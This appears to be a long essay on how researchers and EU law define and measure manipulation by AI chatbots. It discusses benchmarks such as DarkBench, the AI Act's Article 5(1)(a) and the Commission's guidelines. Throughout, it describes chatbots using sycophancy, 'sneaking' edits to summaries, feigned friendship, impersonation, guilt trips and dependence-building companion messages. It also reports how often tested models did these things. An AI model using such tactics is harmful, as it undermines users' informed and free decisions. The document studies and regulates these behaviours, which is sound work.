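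In one study, 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice, and researchers measured their beliefs before and after. The researchers applied four existing methods of detecting manipulation or persuasion to the conversations, but the results didn't correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved. When they instead asked language models to predict the change in belief, the predictions correlated moderately with the actual change, at about 0.3 to 0.5.

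Shen and colleagues see a serious gap here between detecting manipulation and measuring its effects. The detectors may still be right about manipulation. If Leo's parents ignore his nagging, he has still nagged them, and a detector that picks this up is working properly. But a company can't assume that a chatbot with few detectable tactics has little influence on its users. Nor can it treat every change of belief as a sign of manipulation, since people also change their minds when they hear a good argument.

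Other researchers have adapted the idea of "dark patterns", the design tricks that websites use to steer visitors. These projects mostly rely on lists, but they list different things. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) presents a working list of patterns for studying how users perceive them. The researchers built it from older lists of website tricks and from public records of harm, such as cases of chatbots posing as licensed therapists. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and Khan, 2025) sorts manipulative content into seven categories of harm, including economic, emotional and physical harm and harm to autonomy. The researchers tested how well models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 could detect this content. Scores ranged from 65.2 to 89.7 percent, and the models were consistently weak at detecting patterns that undermine autonomy. Many philosophers consider undermining autonomy the main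 thing wrong with manipulation.

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts for *DarkBench*, meant to provoke six kinds of behaviour: favouring the developer's products, feigning friendship to retain users, sycophancy, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and "sneaking" (changing the meaning of a text the user asked the model to summarise or rephrase). They tried the prompts on 14 models, all now outdated, and had three language models judge the answers. On average, 48 percent of the conversations contained the behaviour in question. This doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary use, because the prompts were meant to elicit it.

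A single average again hides differences between categories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest average of the 14 models, but it did worse than GPT-4o on sneaking. The averages also depend on which categories are included. Harmful content seems out of place, because a user who asks for disinformation and gets it has received what he wanted. The last column of the table shows the averages of four models without that category.

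| Model | Sneaking | Harmful content | Average of all six | Average without harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 32% | 30% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 37% | 48% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 71% | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 80% | 55% | 50% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro looks slightly less manipulative than GPT-4 on the published averages, but the order reverses without the doubtful category. The scores for each behaviour stay the same whichever categories the list includes.

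But separate scores can't reveal a behaviour that nobody tested. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that they don't cover nagging or "confirmshaming" (making people feel ashamed of declining an offer), and they expect that confirmshaming may be common in models designed to sell subscriptions. The invented subscription assistant could therefore do well in all six categories and still shame every customer who tries to cancel.

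## How laws define manipulation by lists

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulation by AI systems without defining the word. In the text the Council of the EU adopted in 2024, Article 5(1)(a) lists three kinds of technique: subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" and deceptive. Any one of them is enough to meet this part of the rule, which therefore has the form of a disjunctive account.

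The remaining conditions apply to all three. The technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. It must do this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided. The result must also be significant harm to someone, or a reasonable likelihood of it. Let *S*, *M* and *D* be the AI systems that use each kind of technique, *E* those that distort behaviour in this way, and *H* those that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The Act prohibits the systems in

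(*S* ∪ *M* ∪ *D*) ∩ *E* ∩ *H*

The two added tests exclude many cases of innocent influence that a list alone would wrongly count as manipulation, because innocent influence seldom both impairs people's decisions and seriously harms them. But the tests also exclude any real manipulation that does little harm.

### What the three terms mean

The Act doesn't define the three terms. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain them, though the Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

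Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness. The Commission's examples include images that flash past too quickly to notice and sounds masked by other sounds. They also include misdirection, which draws people's attention to one thing so that they miss another. A trickery theorist would instead classify misdirection as producing a faulty pattern of attention.

Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed, or objectively aim, to influence or control people in a way that undermines their autonomy and free choice. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or features of the situation. Despite the word "purposefully", no human needs to have intended the manipulation. A system may have learned the technique from its training data or because it earned good ratings. This item does not cover a system whose manipulative behaviour is incidental if the provider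 has taken suitable precautions.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. A chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam uses such a technique, but one that makes up a fact by accident may not, especially if the provider has warned users about such errors and built in safeguards.

This list would be circular as a definition of manipulation, since its second item is manipulation. The Commission also calls all three items types of "manipulative techniques", so the word names both the whole class and one of its members. The second item is therefore more like a catch-all for whatever the other two leave out than a separate entry.

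### Features that the guidelines mention

The guidelines offer several candidates for a common element. The most frequent is undermining autonomy, which appears in the explanation of each technique. Another is covertness, which the Commission calls a key element of the prohibition. The Commission also says that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the target's expense, and that the Act aims to stop systems from reducing people to "mere tools".

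However, the Commission qualifies most of these statements. It says that manipulation involves covert techniques "in most cases" and is "often" meant to benefit the manipulator. Covertness can't be a requirement, because Recital 29 of the Act's preamble includes techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist. Benefit to the manipulator can't be a requirement either, since one of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. So the guidelines describe manipulation much as a cluster theorist would, by features it usually has.

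They also describe a language-learning system that uses subliminal techniques openly, with its users' free and informed consent. The Commission does not consider this system manipulative. So even in the Commission's view, using a listed technique is not enough to make an influence manipulation. Manipulation also seems to require some disregard for the user's autonomy. This is a moral condition, like the one in Mandava and Millum's account, and coercion also meets it.

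### Whether distorted behaviour is the common factor

The guidelines call "material distortion of the behaviour" the central concept of Article 5(1)(a). This test of effect would be a common factor if all manipulation, and only manipulation, distorted behaviour, and if the distortion explained why the cases belong together.

Good arguments, library fines and honest warnings all get people to make decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, so this half of the test can't distinguish manipulation from other influence. The distinction must depend on the other half, the impaired ability to make an informed decision. According to the guidelines, an informed decision requires knowledge of the options, their risks and benefits, and the AI system's possible effects on one's own behaviour.

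On a plausible reading, the Act treats five cases as follows.

| AI system | Technique on the list? | Impairs an informed decision? | Significant harm? | Prohibited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashes hidden messages that push people into ruinous investments | Yes, subliminal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poses as a relative and takes someone's savings | Yes, deceptive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lies about what a cheap subscription includes | Yes, deceptive | Yes | No | No |
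| Accidentally gives false medical advice, despite good safeguards | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Openly threatens to delete a user's only family photographs unless he pays his savings | Perhaps, manipulative | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful |

The accidental medical advice has the effect without being manipulation, so the Act needs the list of techniques as well as the test of effect. The threat raises the opposite problem, because its target may know exactly what his options are, as Tonya knows hers when Irving sincerely warns her that he will end their friendship. If the test requires people to be badly informed, it omits pressure that works on well-informed people. Lawyers could argue that the threat is coercion, which other laws cover, but milder pressure would raise the same difficulty.

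The Commission partly avoids this by describing an appreciable impairment as a substantially reduced ability to make "informed and autonomous decisions". Adding "autonomous" allows the description to cover pressure. But the Commission then suggests that material distortion involves "a degree of coercion, manipulation, or deception" beyond lawful persuasion. This explains the effect in terms of the means, so we can't use the effect to identify independently what the means have in common.

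The test of harm only limits the rule's reach. The Commission describes a security exercise that uses manipulative techniques, without trainees' awareness, to teach them about fraudulent emails. It expects no significant harm, so the exercise is lawful under Article 5(1)(a), but it doesn't deny that the techniques are manipulative. The test of distorted behaviour also limits the rule, but it explains more about manipulation than the test of harm does, because it resembles Hanna's proposal that manipulation makes deliberation worse. Even so, the Act uses it to select cases from a list, not to replace the list.

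Regulators have an advantage over philosophers who look for a mistake in each target. Under the guidelines, regulators assess whether a technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the group it affects, though they may consider particular people when the manipulation is highly personalised. They need not wait for the effect to happen. A regulator can therefore assess a nagging chatbot once, without finding out which users gave in against their better judgement, like Nora, and which sensibly decided to give in for the sake of peace, like Ben.

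### A broader test for interface design

By contrast, Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, forbids online platforms to design or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that "otherwise materially distorts or impairs" their ability to make free and informed decisions. The compliance firm Prighter reproduces the article in *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

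Under the AI Act, every listed technique must also have the effect, whereas in Article 25 the effect is a further way of breaking the rule. The word "otherwise" also suggests that deceiving and manipulating people are themselves ways of distorting their decisions. If so, the three items amount to a single test of whether the interface damages free and informed choice, and deception and manipulation are the best-known examples of such damage. Article 25 has no separate test of significant harm.

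That looks like a unified account, but the test has two parts. A decision is free and informed only if it is both, so it fails to be free and informed if it lacks either:

not (free and informed) = not free, or not informed

Article 25 would cover a website that treated its users like Elena, who wasn't informed, or like Paul, who may not have been free. But it would do this by combining two conditions, which is rather like combining trickery and pressure. Someone who thinks autonomy unites freedom and understanding can still call this a single test, and the wording of the law doesn't settle whether they're right.

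Article 25 also lets the Commission issue guidance on specific practices, including giving some choices more prominence than others, repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made, and making a service harder to leave than to join. The repeated requests closely resemble nagging and need not mislead anyone.

However, the article doesn't apply to practices that the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or its data protection regulation already covers. The directive forbids misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make consumers take commercial decisions they wouldn't otherwise have taken. This is close to defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure", again with the same test of effect for both. Neither the directive nor the article has the AI Act's threshold of significant harm.

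### A guilt trip by a chatbot

The subscription assistant tells a departing customer that the team will be heartbroken. She can read the message, so it isn't subliminal. If nobody on the team would care, it is deceptive. If the assistant instead tells her, truthfully, that the company is small and that two people could lose their jobs if customers keep leaving, only "purposefully manipulative" could apply. A message designed to play on her guilt fits the Commission's description of such techniques fairly well, although most customers could resist it.

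The other conditions are harder to meet. The customer knows what the subscription costs and what she will lose by cancelling, so the message may not impair her ability to make an informed decision. Even if guilt does impair it, paying for another month isn't significant harm. Article 5(1)(a) would almost certainly not prohibit the message, whether or not it is manipulation. A consumer authority would have a better chance of acting against it under the rules on aggressive commercial practices.

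The guidelines discuss companion apps, which imitate a friend or partner, but not guilt trips. One of their examples of psychological harm is an app that uses emotional cues to make users dependent on it, and so puts them at risk of suicidal behaviour. The prohibition doesn't cover an app that only makes users more engaged, with no likely harm or unhealthy dependence. A companion app might beg a lonely man every night not to log off. At first he stays for ten more minutes, but after a year he has stopped sleeping properly and no longer sees his friends. The case for prohibiting the app is then much stronger, even if the messages it sends him are the same.

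Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission excludes loneliness because anyone may be lonely, but adds that Article 5(1)(a) may cover its exploitation. Article 5(1)(b) would protect a child in the man's position. It still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but unlike Article 5(1)(a), it does not require an impaired ability to make an informed decision, so it can deal with pressure more easily.

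### Sunstein's approximate definition

Cass Sunstein has proposed a legal right against manipulation. He doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept precisely, but he thinks an approximate definition of its worst forms is enough for law. His own test, whether an influence sufficiently engages people's capacity for reflection, is approximate.

In *Defining Manipulation*, Sunstein says his preferred definitions capture a set of important cases of manipulation, not all of them, and his book offers two different accounts. One of his examples is a hotel that advertises rooms for "just $200 a night" but leaves out $90 in fees. Another is a father who presses his adult child to visit by mentioning the years he spent raising him and how little time he may have left. Legislators can require the hotel to advertise the full price without deciding whether the father is manipulative. Most people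 would probably call him manipulative, but hardly anyone would want a court to intervene. So Sunstein is right that a useful law can cover much less than the everyday concept.

Someone still has to decide which forms of manipulation are the worst. The AI Act does this mostly by the amount of harm, but small losses can add up across many victims. If 100,000 guests each pay an unexpected $90, the hotel collects $9 million. Under the Commission's guidelines, the number of people affected is therefore relevant to whether harm is significant. But this doesn't help a manipulated person who has lost nothing measurable and complains only of how she was treated. A right against manipulation would serve her better if it didn't depend on harm, but the definition of manipulation would then have to exclude innocent influence without relying on a harm requirement.

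### Notice, gaps and new cases

Companies need to know in advance what the law forbids, especially when the penalties are high. Breaking Article 5 can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission gives these fines as one reason to interpret the prohibitions narrowly. The maximum is the same for all three techniques. Klenk might question this, because he thinks that different grounds for calling something manipulation need different responses. A list gives companies good notice only if its items are specific. A hotel can easily follow a rule like "state the full price". But a chatbot developer who is told "don't use purposefully manipulative techniques" still has to work out what counts as manipulation, which is much the same question that philosophers have been asking.

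Lists of specific techniques leave gaps. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act covered only subliminal techniques, and manipulative and deceptive ones were added after amendments from the European Parliament. A chatbot that impersonated a man's daughter could have escaped the original wording, because he would have consciously heard everything it said. To notice this gap, members of the Parliament needed some idea of what the prohibition was for.

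Sunstein compares defining manipulation to interpretation as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin understood it. Dworkin thought, roughly, that judges should look for principles that both fit earlier decisions and show them in their best light. A judge who meets a new technique could likewise ask what best justifies prohibiting the techniques already on the list. The answer might be that they all undermine people's control over their own decisions. This would give her a reason to extend the rule to the new technique, even if coercion undermines that control too. But she could still face disputes about the concept. If the Act prohibits "manipulative" techniques and she thinks the new one is coercive, she can't conclude from the principle alone that the word applies.

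Legislators can also add a specific practice to a list of prohibitions without a theory of manipulation. For example, Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) explains that a regulation of July 2026 adds two prohibitions to Article 5 from 2 December 2026, concerning AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

Regulators were slower to use the existing prohibitions. These became enforceable in August 2025, but early in 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced action under them. The Commission did reach preliminary findings about TikTok's design under the Digital Services Act. The University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) discusses those findings mainly in terms of the systemic risks that a platform's design can create, such as harm to minors' mental well-being. It also cites the law's warning against practices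 that manipulate users, but a regulator who can show that a design creates such risks may not need to decide whether the design manipulates anyone.
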